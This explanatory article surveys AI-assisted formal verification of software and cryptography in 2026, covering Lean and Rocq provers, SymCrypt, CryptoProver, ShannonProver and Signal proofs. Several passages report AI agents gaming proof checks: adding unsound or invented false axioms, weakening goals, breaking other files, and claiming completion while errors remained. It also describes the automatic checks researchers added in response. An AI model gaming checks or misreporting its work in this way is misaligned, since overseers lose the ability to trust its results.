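Claude was best at repairing proofs after a change. Adding vectors (lists of values) to the language affected more than 30 files and took one day. People were reluctant to change seL4 at all when they had to make this kind of repair by hand, so fast repair may matter as much as the speed of the first proof.

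When a proof needed a new argument, Claude often chose the wrong strategy. To show that writing through one reference keeps the others valid, it tried to prove that all references that exist at the same time are connected by paths through the data. This is false, because a program can create two references independently. The correct argument is that the new value has the same type as the old one, so every path into it still leads somewhere valid. Claude also proposed an unsuitable way to represent types with several variants, and Sergey had to design another. In one lemma, Claude kept writing a comparison backwards, and Sergey fixed it by hand. The proof for function calls took two days of work and required human ideas.

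Sergey rarely wrote proof steps himself. He read outlines, had Claude split large goals into named lemmas, and asked for a counterexample when a goal looked false. He estimates that this steering made up about 30 percent of the effort. Three failed proofs exposed errors in the rules, including a design flaw that made the checker reject valid programs.

Sergey thinks the method worked partly because proofs of this type are common in the literature, and warns that it might work less well on less standard ones, such as those in Iris. Kan's team later had Claude prove every lemma in Iris's core, but Claude was given the lemmas, so the warning still applies to new developments of that kind.

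### What still defeats AI provers

Many older tests are no longer very informative. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon in which agents running Anthropic's Fable 5 delegate parts of a proof to other agents. The system proved or disproved 597 of 600 goals in an industrial test set. The team then generated harder goals from Rust programs, where a proof also has to deal with loops and numbers of limited size. The system proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000, with half an hour for each. Some of the rest may be false, because the generator was designed to produce some false statements too.

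Agents have more trouble when they must design the lemmas themselves. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave them 43 software projects, each with several modules and human-reviewed specifications, and asked for both the code and the proofs. The best agent in August 2026 completed 27 projects and proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. Most failures involved properties that span several modules. The agents tried to prove each specification separately when they needed to build a shared set of lemmas first, and on harder projects they sometimes rewrote code in one place and broke proofs in another. Ganguly and colleagues point out that Lean checks whether each step works, so problems caused by dividing a proof poorly may not appear until many steps later.

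Error messages can keep a model working on an approach that cannot succeed. Fiducia's *I Spent $3,000 on Claude Trying to Prove a Theorem* describes how Claude worked for four days on a Rocq proof about Rust's borrowing rules, compiling more than 3,000 times. Each error message concerned the latest tactic, so Claude kept trying small variations of failing approaches and left five lemmas unproved. A student then finished the proof in two days. The article attributes Claude's failure to a lack of mathematical insight, but the student built on an approach that Claude had suggested in its fourth attempt. Claude had trouble recognizing early that it should drop bad ideas, and trouble connecting the good one to the existing proof.

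Often the missing piece is an invariant. de Moura, in *Lean*, shows Claude Code proving that 2 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = n(n + 1) by induction, which is straightforward. Suppose a program computes the same sum with a running total t:

```
loop(0, t)     = t
loop(n + 1, t) = loop(n, t + n + 1)
```

The claim is now that 2 × loop(n, 0) = n(n + 1). Induction fails whatever tactics we use, because it lets us assume the formula only for a total that starts at 0, and after one step the total is n + 1. We have to prove a stronger statement, that 2 × loop(n, t) = n(n + 1) + 2t for every t. Induction then works, and setting t = 0 gives the original claim. An AI prover is unlikely to fail on a case this small, but for Move the stronger statement was the invariant with 35 clauses. Sergey expects the bottleneck to shift from writing proofs to designing such invariants.

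Slow checking limits how many ideas an agent can try. In the Amazon system, loading Lean's libraries takes tens of seconds, but once they are loaded, a check takes about 0.2 seconds. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents, so Ganguly and colleagues keep a pool of servers ready for them.

Long programs are also difficult to prove correct because a tool must first turn the code into proof goals, and with Lean's standard machinery the time this took grew faster than the program's length. Lean's developers have written a new framework that kept the time proportional to length in a test with up to 1,000 repeated commands. They consider the framework necessary for anything as large as Signal.

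The most recent evidence suggests that agents are also getting better at designing proofs. After the port, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active work to make CompCert's output faster. Without further human input, it added three new optimisations to the Lean version and proved them correct, using invariants it devised itself to link the original program with the optimised one. Compiled programs ran in 11.7 percent less time than with the original CompCert, although compiling took twice as long. In the Rocq version, the same model added no new optimisation pass and cut running time by 2.3 percent. Faster feedback may explain part of the difference, since the model completed 106 full builds in Lean and 40 in Rocq, but one run in each system is too few to be sure.

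## Proving that cryptographic code follows its standard

AI provers do best when people have already established what is true, as the developers of Iris and CompCert had. Cryptographic code comes close to this because a public standard already specifies what each function must compute. This is one reason specialists verified it long before AI could help.

The code is also short, and a great deal depends on it. ML-KEM, the main standard for agreeing on a secret key in a way that should resist attacks by quantum computers, takes about 2,300 lines of Rust in Microsoft's cryptographic library. Apple's cryptographic library runs on more than 2.5 billion devices.

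Finally, very small slips matter. ML-KEM constantly needs remainders after division by 3,329, and programmers replace the division with a multiplication and a shift. In simplified form, the routine that Ho and colleagues use as an example does this:

```
reduce(x):
    quotient = (x * 1290168) >> 32      (divide by 2³², round down)
    return x - quotient * 3329
```

The constant is 2³²/3329, rounded up. For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the routine correctly returns 1,671. If the programmer had rounded down instead, to 1,290,167, the routine would fail on only one of the inputs it has to handle, which run from 0 to 6,657. Given 3,329, it would return 3,329 instead of 0. A test of 100 random inputs would miss the error more than 98 percent of the time.

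Real code has had errors of about this size. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52603 · Wolfssl · Wolfssl* (2026) lists one in the wolfSSL library, whose ML-KEM code for ARM processors compared only half of an incoming ciphertext with the expected one, so an attacker could alter the other half. Apple used formal verification to find a missing step in an early version of its code for ML-DSA, the matching standard for digital signatures, before the code reached its products. In rare cases, the omission could have corrupted results without the existing tests detecting it. Apple's May 2026 account describes a proof of more than 50,000 steps by specialists and does not mention AI.

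### What the proofs cover

PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* lists three properties to check in low-level cryptographic code. The program must never do anything undefined, such as reading outside an array. It must be functionally correct, which here means that it computes what the standard prescribes. Its running time must not reveal secret data. Most AI-written proofs about cryptographic code cover the first two properties. For Rust, they usually also show that the program never panics, or stops with an error, for example because a number has grown too large.

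A function can return the right answer and still leak secrets through its running time. In January 2026, the maintainers of RustCrypto, a collection of cryptographic libraries, addressed such a leak in their ML-DSA code. Project Eleven's *PQ implementation vulnerabilities volume 1* traces it to one line that divides a number derived from the private key. On some processors, some divisions take longer than others, so an attacker who timed the code could learn something about the key. That line would still pass a proof of functional correctness because the quotient is right.

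Even careful source code can compile to a program whose timing reveals secrets. Programmers avoid branching on a secret bit by turning it into a mask of all zeros or all ones and combining the mask with the data, but PQShield explains that the compiler may undo this precaution. Ho and colleagues therefore leave timing out of their proofs and rely on Microsoft's separate tests of the compiled program.

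Amazon gets stronger guarantees by proving properties of assembly code, which no compiler will rearrange afterwards. In *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, Kostic and Chapman (2026) count 63 such proofs for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, covering memory safety, functional correctness and constant running time. The proofs for Amazon's C code are weaker and mainly show that it uses memory and data types safely.

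None of this shows that the scheme is secure. If ML-KEM had a mathematical weakness, a perfect implementation would have it too. Ruling that out takes a different kind of proof, such as the ones Google DeepMind's agents wrote for Signal.

### From the standard to a checked proof

Microsoft is gradually moving SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, from C to Rust. Ho and colleagues prove that the Rust code follows the standards, and their September 2026 report describes the work from start to finish.

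The team begins by transcribing the standard into Lean, by hand or with an agent's help. The transcription follows the standard's pseudocode line by line where possible, even keeping clumsy loops, so that a reviewer can compare the two. Lean can also run the transcription, which lets the team test it against official examples of inputs and outputs. They also prove some things that the standard only asserts. One concerns the number-theoretic transform (NTT), a relative of the Fourier transform that ML-KEM uses to multiply polynomials quickly. The team proved that the standard's pseudocode for the NTT preserves addition and multiplication. This care is needed, since Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports flaws in libraries sold as verified.

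Next, a tool called Charon extracts the Rust compiler's intermediate version of the code, and another called Aeneas translates that into Lean functions. Rust's compiler guarantees that as long as one reference can modify a piece of data, no other reference can access it. Aeneas uses this guarantee to avoid the reasoning about memory that added to the work on seL4. For example, a Rust function that changes an array in place becomes a Lean function that takes an array and returns an updated copy.

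The translation also makes every possible crash explicit. In `reduce`, a multiplication could overflow and the subtraction could go below zero, so each of these steps returns either a number or a failure. The theorem for `reduce` states that for every x below 2 × 3,329, the function does not fail and returns the remainder of x after division by 3,329. Lean's automation steps through the function and leaves three goals, which a single tactic proves: the second multiplication does not overflow, the subtraction does not go below zero, and the result is the correct remainder.

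Agents handle the functions that are too hard for this. They first write a statement for every Rust function, with its preconditions and loop invariants, and leave all the proofs open. Settling the statements first keeps them from discovering a missing precondition halfway through a proof. After people review the statements about the library's public functions, agents fill in the proofs in parallel. They may not change the specification, the axioms or the Rust code without human approval. This restriction is necessary because models still try to get proofs accepted by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the goal, as Ho and colleagues found.

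Since Lean's kernel checks the proofs, reviewers can concentrate on the specification, which is a small part of the whole:

| Component | Lines of Rust | Lines of core specification | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 (hash function) | 1,741 | 140 | 10,823 |
| ML-KEM | 2,349 | 308 | 25,389 |
| AES and AES-GCM (encryption) | 3,194 | 205 | 21,815 |
| ML-DSA | 3,352 | 500 | 35,006 |
| FrodoKEM | 1,337 | 347 | 15,532 |
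| All components, including smaller ones | 16,680 | 2,827 | 124,777 |

People also have to trust things that Lean does not check, including the Rust compiler, Charon and Aeneas. Aeneas does not support raw pointers or concurrency, so the team modelled the few functions that need unsupported features by hand. They also modelled 133 operations that give direct access to special processor instructions. For 122 of them, they wrote ordinary Rust code that imitates the instruction, which they could test on real hardware. For the other 11, they assumed what the operation does.

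Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports that the verified SHA-3 and ML-KEM code is in preview builds of Windows, but the ML-DSA and FrodoKEM code is experimental.

### What the SymCrypt proofs cost

The agents proved about 5,100 theorems. The proofs average 7.5 lines for each line of Rust, compared with 23 for each line of C in seL4. Ho and colleagues estimate that verifying an algorithm from scratch now costs a few dollars per line of Rust on average, though the cost varies a lot by algorithm and model. At three dollars a line, the whole project would cost about $50,000. Each line of seL4 took half a day of expert work.

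This comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should. A cryptographic routine takes some bytes and returns others, so its proof does not need invariants that hold across an entire operating system. Rust also removes the need for much of the reasoning about memory. Ho and colleagues do not estimate the cost of the specialists' time, which went into reviewing statements and building tools, including 29,000 lines of Lean that support Aeneas.

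The same caution applies to the change in speed. The NTT layer of ML-KEM alone took six months, while another whole algorithm later took about a week, plus a few days of review. The tools improved along with the models, and later algorithms could build on earlier ones. ML-DSA, for example, uses the same verified SHA-3 code as ML-KEM. For these reasons, Ho and colleagues do not try to calculate how much of the gain came from AI.

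They did compare Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol directly on seven hard proofs, each of which they thought would take a person hours and hundreds of lines of Lean. Only Opus 5 finished all seven, each within a single session, and it was about 2.8 times faster and 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.8. These speed and cost figures are averages over successful runs only, so they leave out any time and money the other models spent on proofs they never finished. The sample is small, but here the tools stayed the same and only the model changed.

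One of the more surprising proofs shows that a loop in ML-KEM always stops. The loop collects 256 random numbers below 3,329 from a stream of bytes produced by SHA-3. It reads three bytes at a time as two 12-bit numbers and discards any that are too large, with no limit on how many it may discard. Manuel Barbosa and Peter Schwabe had found an argument that the loop must stop. SHA-3 produces the stream by repeating a permutation of a finite set of states, so it must eventually return to the starting state. That state contains 43 suitable groups of three zero bytes, and each group supplies two zeros, which are below 3,329. Every full cycle therefore yields at least 86 acceptable numbers, and three cycles are enough. A cycle may be astronomically long, but the theorem only requires that the loop stops. An agent turned the argument into 1,400 lines of Lean in less than an hour.

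### Bugs that the proofs exposed

Sometimes a proof failed because the code was wrong. SymCrypt's SHA-3 code can deliver its output over several calls, copying it in blocks of eight bytes. Suppose a call asks for 11 bytes when three are left over from the previous block. The code should write those three and then the next eight. Instead, it wrote the eight at the beginning, overwriting the first three, and left the last three places unfilled. The agent could not finish the proof for this case, so it drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. Microsoft's engineers found the bug independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations.

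A more dangerous bug turned up in an existing Rust version of FrodoKEM, a more conservative alternative to ML-KEM. In both schemes, the sender encrypts a secret with the receiver's public key, and the receiver decrypts it with the private key. An attacker can send doctored ciphertexts and try to learn about the private key from the results. To prevent this, the receiver's program encrypts the decrypted secret again and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. If they differ, the program returns an unrelated value from which the attacker learns nothing. This is the check that covered only half of the ciphertext in wolfSSL.

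The comparison must not stop at the first difference, because its running time would then show where that difference was. So the program goes through both arrays of 16-bit numbers to the end and collects every differing bit in a mask, which is zero only if the arrays are equal. From the mask it should compute 0xFF for "equal" or 0x00 for "different". The Rust code subtracted 1 from the mask as a 32-bit number, shifted the result right by 8 bits and kept the last 8 bits. It should have shifted by 16:

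| Difference mask | Mask minus 1, in 32 bits | Result with a shift of 8 | Result with a shift of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x0000 (arrays equal) | 0xFFFFFFFF | 0xFF, equal | 0xFF, equal |
| 0x0001 | 0x00000000 | 0x00, different | 0x00, different |
| 0x1235 | 0x00001234 | 0x12, neither | 0x00, different |
| 0xFFFF | 0x0000FFFE | **0xFF, equal** | 0x00, different |

A shift of 8 keeps the upper half of the 16-bit number. For a mask of 0xFFFF, that half is all ones, so the function reports that two different arrays are equal. A shift of 16 removes every bit that a nonzero mask can leave, so ones remain only if the mask was zero and the subtraction wrapped around.

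We should expect a mask of 0xFFFF during an attack on the versions of FrodoKEM that use all 16 bits. If a doctored ciphertext unwraps to a different secret, encrypting that secret gives thousands of unrelated numbers, and in every bit position at least one of them will almost certainly differ from the original. The program then returns a value that depends on the unwrapped secret, which the check should prevent. An obvious test could easily miss the problem, because changing one low bit in one number gives a mask such as 0x0001, which the faulty code handles correctly. It handles only 256 of the 65,535 nonzero masks correctly.

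FrodoKEM's official C code had failed at the same point before. *ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, a message to a standards mailing list in December 2020, pointed out that the code's comparison rarely rejected bad ciphertexts. The faulty line was different, but it also treated a mask of 0xFFFF as "equal". In Lean, a single line states the requirement that the result is 0xFF if the arrays are equal and 0x00 otherwise. This is false for the old Rust code, but Lean's automation proves the statement without help once the shift is 16.

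### CryptoProver

Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at Stanford, gave an agent a larger share of the design. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes their system, CryptoProver, which is built around Claude Code. In August 2026 they reported its results on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses for elliptic-curve cryptography. Ehrenborg (2026) notes in *GSAI Seminar March 2026* that a human expert can take days to verify one of the library's hard functions.

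CryptoProver works with Verus, a verifier that lets specifications and proofs be written alongside Rust code. An automatic solver called Z3 checks whether each step holds, so people must trust the solver as well, as with HACL\*. Sun and colleagues supplied the specifications of the library's public functions and a set of arithmetic facts, including 48 axioms. The agent had to devise and prove all the intermediate specifications and lemmas.

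With Claude Fable 5, the agent finished in 11.4 hours for $466.99, without changing any executable code. Its proofs had less than half as many lines as the human ones, and 108 of its 196 proof functions had no counterpart in the human version. This suggests it was not just reproducing a public proof from memory. With the older Opus 4.8, the agent also succeeded, but it took 62.3 hours and cost $856.55.

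The library's original verifiers reported that three people spent five months of focused effort on it. Sun and colleagues warn against comparing this with the agent's 11.4 hours. The five months are calendar time, and the agent started with the public specifications, the arithmetic facts and the order in which to tackle the files. Sun and colleagues had also tuned the system on this library. Still, the result shows that the remaining work, which used to need experts, now costs a few hundred dollars.

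CryptoProver then verified RustCrypto's chacha20 cipher, an implementation that nobody had verified before. People wrote the specification from the published standard, and Opus 4.8 produced the proof in 15 minutes for $4.14. The proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions for particular processors. For both libraries, the proofs establish functional correctness but do not cover timing.

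An earlier attempt on curve25519-dalek shows why the result needed so much checking. That version of the system cost $1,452 and reported closing 97.1 percent of the proof obligations. An audit then found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms the agent had made up, ten of which were false. One false axiom was that any string of bytes is the correct compressed form of any point on the curve. Anyone who assumes this can "prove" in one line that the compression function works. Another five proofs caused proofs in other files to fail.

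The instructions forbade both kinds of behaviour, but no program enforced those bans. The one rule a program did enforce, against changing the specification under proof, was not broken in any of the 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues therefore added automatic checks that reject new axioms, damage to other files and several other shortcuts. They also restarted the agent more often, because every invented axiom they traced came from a long session. In a fresh session, the same model proved correct versions of all 11 statements for $45.

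The checks seem to matter even with a stronger model. Sun and colleagues gave Fable 5 the same task in ordinary Claude Code, without their checks or special tools. The run cost $1,117.17 and left seven errors, although the model reported that it was done. They ran each setup only once, so the difference in cost may be partly due to chance.

### Where people still did the work

AI helped other teams less in 2026. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes work by the company Runtime Verification on software that produces short cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly. Like Microsoft's team, the company's team translated Rust into Lean, using Aeneas or a similar tool, Hax. They then tried two specialised AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph.

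Their main example is a function that decides how far to shrink some data in one round. In the simplest case, it returns the smaller of the distance to the final size and a fixed maximum. In February 2026, Aleph proved that the result never exceeds the maximum and, when no other limit applies, never exceeds the distance. Both facts are obvious on paper, but proving them required working through the translated code and, in one case, ruling out a subtraction that goes below zero. Four more theorems about the same function were still unproved when the report appeared in May.

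Klaus and colleagues found that the AI provers handled branches, simple arithmetic and the clutter added by translation well. People still had to find loop invariants, choose the right algebraic lemmas and decide what to assume about outside code. They admit that their evidence is thin, consisting of two completed theorems and some informal trials. A few months later, Microsoft's agents did write loop invariants. Newer models probably explain some of the difference, but Microsoft's team had also built far more automation for its agents to use.

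Aeneas also could not translate some of the production code, such as functions written to work with many number types. Klaus and colleagues therefore rewrote the mathematical core of one function as a simpler program and verified that. The theorem covers only the rewritten version, and they relied only on their own judgement that it matches the code people run. Microsoft's team avoided most such rewriting by extending Aeneas until it accepted their code as it stood.

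In one project at Amazon, Kostic and Chapman wrote all their assembly proofs for ML-KEM by hand and used AI only to improve documentation. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out, they turned to ML-DSA, which is built similarly but uses larger numbers. They gave Claude the ML-KEM code, its proof and the ML-DSA code, and asked for the ML-DSA proof. Claude's draft of the NTT proofs needed debugging, and the work took two weeks. The ML-KEM proof of the next routine had taken 2,800 lines for 150 lines of code. For the ML-DSA version, they let Claude run the proof assistant itself, and with some steering the proof was done in a week.

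Both of those proofs had a close example to follow. Kostic and Chapman next want to work without one, and to have agents alternate between making the code faster and proving it correct again. Microsoft's team has already tried something similar with ML-DSA. An agent wrote the Rust code, the team optimised it, and the verified result checks signatures more than twice as fast as SymCrypt's existing C code.

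## Proving that a cryptographic scheme or protocol is secure

Even a perfect implementation of ML-KEM is insecure if someone can break the scheme itself. Cryptographers guard against this with a security reduction, a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be hard. The belief that nobody can solve this problem in feasible time is called a hardness assumption, and it is unproven.

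Two decades ago, the cryptographer Shai Halevi observed that researchers in the field "generate more proofs than we carefully verify". *ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) quotes the remark and adds that some flaws were found only after publication or even standardization. A machine-checked reduction would avoid this problem, but the one for ML-KEM took more than ten experts one or two years.

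### Turning an attacker into a solver

ElGamal, a textbook encryption scheme, has a reduction short enough to follow in full. The scheme uses a large set of numbers that can be multiplied and divided, and a fixed number g whose powers include every number in the set. The receiver picks a secret x and publishes gˣ. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a fresh random y and sends gʸ together with m × gˣʸ. The receiver uses x to compute gˣʸ from gʸ, then divides by it to recover m.

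The hardness assumption, called decisional Diffie–Hellman or DDH, is that someone who sees gˣ, gʸ and a third number cannot tell whether the third number is gˣʸ or a random power gᶻ. The proof compares two games. In both, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to guess which one it was:

```
Game 0 (real scheme)               Game 1 (altered)

pick random x, y                   pick random x, y, z
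show the attacker g^x              show the attacker g^x
attacker chooses m0 and m1         attacker chooses m0 and m1
toss a coin b                      toss a coin b
send g^y and m_b * g^(xy)          send g^y and m_b * g^z
attacker guesses b                 attacker guesses b
```

In Game 1, multiplying by the random number gᶻ makes every result equally likely, whichever message was encrypted, so the attacker learns nothing and guesses correctly exactly half the time. Suppose that in Game 0 the attacker guesses correctly with probability ½ + α, where α is called the attacker's advantage.

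We can now build a DDH solver around this attacker. The solver receives gˣ, gʸ and a number Z, which is either gˣʸ or random. It gives the attacker gˣ as the public key, tosses the coin itself, and sends gʸ and m_b × Z. If the attacker guesses the coin correctly, the solver answers that Z is gˣʸ, and otherwise that Z is random. When Z is gˣʸ, the attacker is playing Game 0, so the solver answers gˣʸ with probability ½ + α. When Z is random, the attacker is playing Game 1, so the solver answers gˣʸ with probability ½. The solver can therefore tell the two cases apart with advantage α. An attacker that was right 60 percent of the time would give us a solver with an advantage of 10 percent, and the DDH assumption rules out any feasible solver that good.

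A game hop replaces one game with a slightly different one. The proof for ElGamal needs only one hop, while proofs for deployed schemes chain many together.

### What the bound guarantees

The reduction above covers one message. If the attacker sees q encrypted messages, a standard argument replaces gˣʸ with a random number in the first message, then in the second, and so on. Each of the q hops can add up to one DDH advantage. Many proofs also have a step that fails with some small probability ε, for example if two random numbers happen to coincide. The general form of the result is:

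*attacker's advantage against the scheme ≤ q × solver's advantage against the hard problem + ε*

The solver runs for about as long as the attacker does, so both advantages refer to a similar amount of computing.

Suppose no feasible solver has an advantage above 2⁻¹²⁸, and the attacker sees 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) messages. If we ignore ε for now, the proof guarantees that the attacker's advantage is at most 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁸⁸. This is still very small, but it is about a trillion times larger than the bound for the hard problem. To guarantee 2⁻¹²⁸ for the scheme, the designers would need a problem with a bound of 2⁻¹⁶⁸, which means longer keys and slower code. The scheme may well be stronger than the proof guarantees, because a loss in the proof doesn't imply that any attack can exploit it. For ElGamal, a cleverer reduction avoids the loss, but for many other schemes nobody has found one.

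The "small" term can turn out to be the larger of the two. Suppose the proof fails whenever two of 2⁴⁰ random 128-bit blocks are the same. There are about 2⁷⁹ pairs of blocks, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so ε is about 2⁻⁴⁹, far more than 2⁻⁸⁸. With 256-bit blocks, ε would be about 2⁻¹⁷⁷, which is negligible. A proof checker accepts both theorems, and would also accept one whose bound is greater than 1 and therefore guarantees nothing, so someone has to read the bound and decide whether it is good enough.

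### Symbolic and computational proofs

A reduction is a computational proof. It treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program with limited time, and it bounds the probability that an attack succeeds. A symbolic proof instead assumes that cryptography is perfect. The attacker can intercept, drop, replay and recombine messages, but cannot decrypt one without the right key. This makes the search for attacks much simpler, so tools such as ProVerif and Tamarin can do most of it automatically. However, as Ma and colleagues note, these tools cannot express how likely an attack is to succeed.

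A proof that assumes ideal cryptography can miss real attacks. ChaCha20, a widely used cipher, encrypts by combining each bit of the message with a secret bit, so anyone who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. The characters "1" and "9" differ in only one bit in the usual encoding. An attacker who knows where the amount appears in an encrypted payment order can therefore change 100 into 900 without knowing the key. This attack doesn't exist in a symbolic model that assumes nobody can alter ChaCha20's output without the key. A computational proof would have to include the assumption that nobody can alter a ciphertext undetected, which is false for ChaCha20 alone. In practice, software combines the cipher with Poly1305, which computes a short tag that reveals any change.

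Symbolic analysis is still good at finding errors in a protocol's logic, such as those that arise when messages arrive in an unexpected order or an attacker steals some of the keys. Signal uses a protocol called the Double Ratchet to change its keys during a conversation. Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) analysed all of its features, largely automatically, and found three attacks. Researchers sometimes use both symbolic and computational analysis. *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* (Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues, 2023) describes a symbolic analysis in ProVerif and a computational one in CryptoVerif of PQXDH, the protocol with which two Signal users agree on their first key. The researchers found imprecise passages in the specification but no serious flaw in the design.

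CryptoVerif automates computational proofs by choosing from a fixed set of game hops. According to Ma and colleagues, an argument outside this set needs extensive manual guidance or cannot be carried out at all. Proof assistants can express any reduction, but until recently a person had to write every step. AI provers could write those steps instead.

### ShannonProver

Ma and colleagues, most of them at UC Berkeley, built ShannonProver for EasyCrypt, a proof assistant designed for this kind of proof. In EasyCrypt, each game is a small program, and the user proves that two programs behave identically or differ only with a small probability. A cryptographer writes the scheme, the definition of security, the assumptions and the main theorem. One AI agent, the decomposer, then invents the intermediate games and lemmas, and other agents try to prove the lemmas. A failed attempt often shows that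 an invariant is too weak or a hop between games is too large, so the decomposer revises its plan. It is not allowed to change the definitions or the main theorem.

The team first let agents use EasyCrypt directly and studied how they failed. In one run, an agent had found a lemma about a procedure and only needed to apply it where the game called that procedure. Instead, it used a command that replaces every call with the procedure's full text. EasyCrypt accepted the command, but the lemma no longer matched anything, and the agent spent 35 minutes on the attempt that followed. In another run, an agent proposed the right plan four times but never applied the lemma it needed, because it could not work out the lemma's arguments.

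ShannonProver therefore includes an ordinary program that lists which lemmas fit the current goal and fills in whatever arguments the goal determines. The agent still chooses the strategy. When an agent gets stuck, a second program starts a new one from an earlier point in the proof, with a record of what has failed. In a test on 40 lemmas with Claude Opus 4.8, this raised the success rate on the harder types from 67 to 90 percent. Much of the gain came simply from having a second agent, which could finish the proof after the first had stopped running.

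The three case studies had quite different results:

| Scheme | Original human effort | Result with ShannonProver | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | a few person-months (estimate) | complete proof | about 5 hours |
| MEE-CBC | about two person-weeks | three main theorems and 33 helper lemmas | about 2 hours |
| CMAC | three person-months | 299 of 333 statements, without the main theorem | not reported |

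The proof for ChaCha20-Poly1305 cost about $420. The figure for human effort is an estimate based on similar projects because no record of it remains. Claude Opus 5 split the proof into lemmas and revised about a fifth of them after seeing attempts to prove them. Opus 5 also completed the proof in an ordinary coding tool, taking 8 hours, while Opus 4.8 failed. In this comparison, the specialized system saved time, but success depended on using the stronger model. Each figure comes from a single proof.

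Agents sometimes found better arguments than the experts had. One lemma in the ChaCha20-Poly1305 proof bounds the chance that a fresh tag matches an earlier one by adding up a bound for each pair of tags. This is a typical source of the ε term. The human proof tracks the length of the list of pairs and distinguishes four cases, which takes 73 lines. The agent used a simpler invariant, that a flag is set exactly when the pair at the chosen position matches, and needed 41 lines. In a blind comparison, experts preferred the agent's proof of this lemma on every criterion, though they often preferred the human proofs for other lemmas that need an invariant or a game hop.

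MEE-CBC, which combines an authentication code with block-by-block encryption, was the easiest case for the agents. They could rely on an existing verified library for the encryption part. For the original proof, an expert EasyCrypt user had spent one week on the new part, showing that an attacker cannot forge messages, and another week extending the result to a model of the implementation. Experts who knew the development told Ma and colleagues that the new part had needed little human insight and that AI agents would have automated it. They thought the judgement was in choosing the right abstractions and dividing up the proof.

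The researchers who formalised the security proof of CMAC, an authentication code built from a block cipher, had to fix small problems in the published proof and redesign a part that could not be formalised as written. As a result, their machine-checked bound is looser than the published one. The experts thought agents could have sped up this work a great deal, partly by exposing the problems sooner. The experiment did not test this, because the agents only had to prove lemmas that the researchers had already formulated. Even so, the agents left 29 statements unproved, including the main theorem.

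CMAC is also the only one of the three whose proof scripts are not public. Opus may have seen the scripts for ChaCha20-Poly1305 and MEE-CBC in training, since both come with EasyCrypt. The difference in results may have other causes, and agents did find new proofs for most of CMAC's lemmas. Still, the two complete proofs are weaker evidence of how agents would do on entirely new schemes than the hours and dollars spent on them suggest.

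### Signal Shot

A reduction is about a scheme as specified, while the proofs about SymCrypt are about code. A user needs both, and the code must satisfy the reduction's assumptions. If the reduction assumes that a key is deleted after use but the code keeps a copy, messages can leak even though both proofs are correct.

Signal Shot, a project of the Beneficial AI Foundation, set out to join the two for Signal. Tegmark (2026) presented its plan in April in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*. One group would prove that Signal's protocols are secure, and another would prove that its Rust functions do what they should, using the translator Aeneas as Microsoft did. The next stage would connect the two sets of proofs. After that, the project would cover session management and the security of the protocols in combination. People would write the specifications, and coding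 agents could write the proofs. People would still check that the proofs are readable and easy to maintain, which matters if the code is going to change.

Much of the groundwork already existed. Braga's *PQXDH in Lean* formalises the protocol along the lines of the earlier analysis by Bhargavan's group, and uses the Lean library VCV-io to define the security games, including the one for DDH. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how the company Cryspen worked with Signal on SPQR, an addition to the Double Ratchet that protects against quantum computers. Formal analysis accompanied SPQR's design from the beginning.

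### AlphaProof Code

In November 2026, seven months after Tegmark's presentation, Google DeepMind published proofs that connect Signal's security to its compiled code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes them as the first such proofs for the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol. Sam Schlesinger of Google, a co-author of the paper, is also listed as a collaborator on Signal Shot.

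Researchers and several AI models first translated Signal's security goals into Lean specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The team also needed a machine model, which defines in Lean what each AArch64 instruction does to registers and memory. AArch64 is the 64-bit ARM instruction set, which most phones use. Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon then searched for proofs on their own. A gatekeeping step accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification, so an agent could not succeed by proving something easier.

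Chaudhuri and colleagues count about 6.5 million lines of proof, while the summary of the announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri gives the more cautious figure of over three million. At 6.5 million lines, the proof is more than thirty times as long as seL4's. Much of this length is probably due to working on machine code. Microsoft's team could rely on Rust's guarantees about memory, but machine code has only instructions that read and write numbered memory cells, so the agents had to prove such facts themselves. In return, the Rust compiler and the translation tools are no longer part of the trusted base. If the compiler had introduced an error that broke one of the proved properties, the proof would have failed.

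*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) welcomed the result, and a commenter asked who was going to read six million lines. Nobody has to read the proofs, because Lean checks them, but people do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but about nine times as much as the core specifications for all of Microsoft's SymCrypt work. Agents audited the development and marked about 1 percent of it for reviewers to look at again.

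### What the Signal proofs cover

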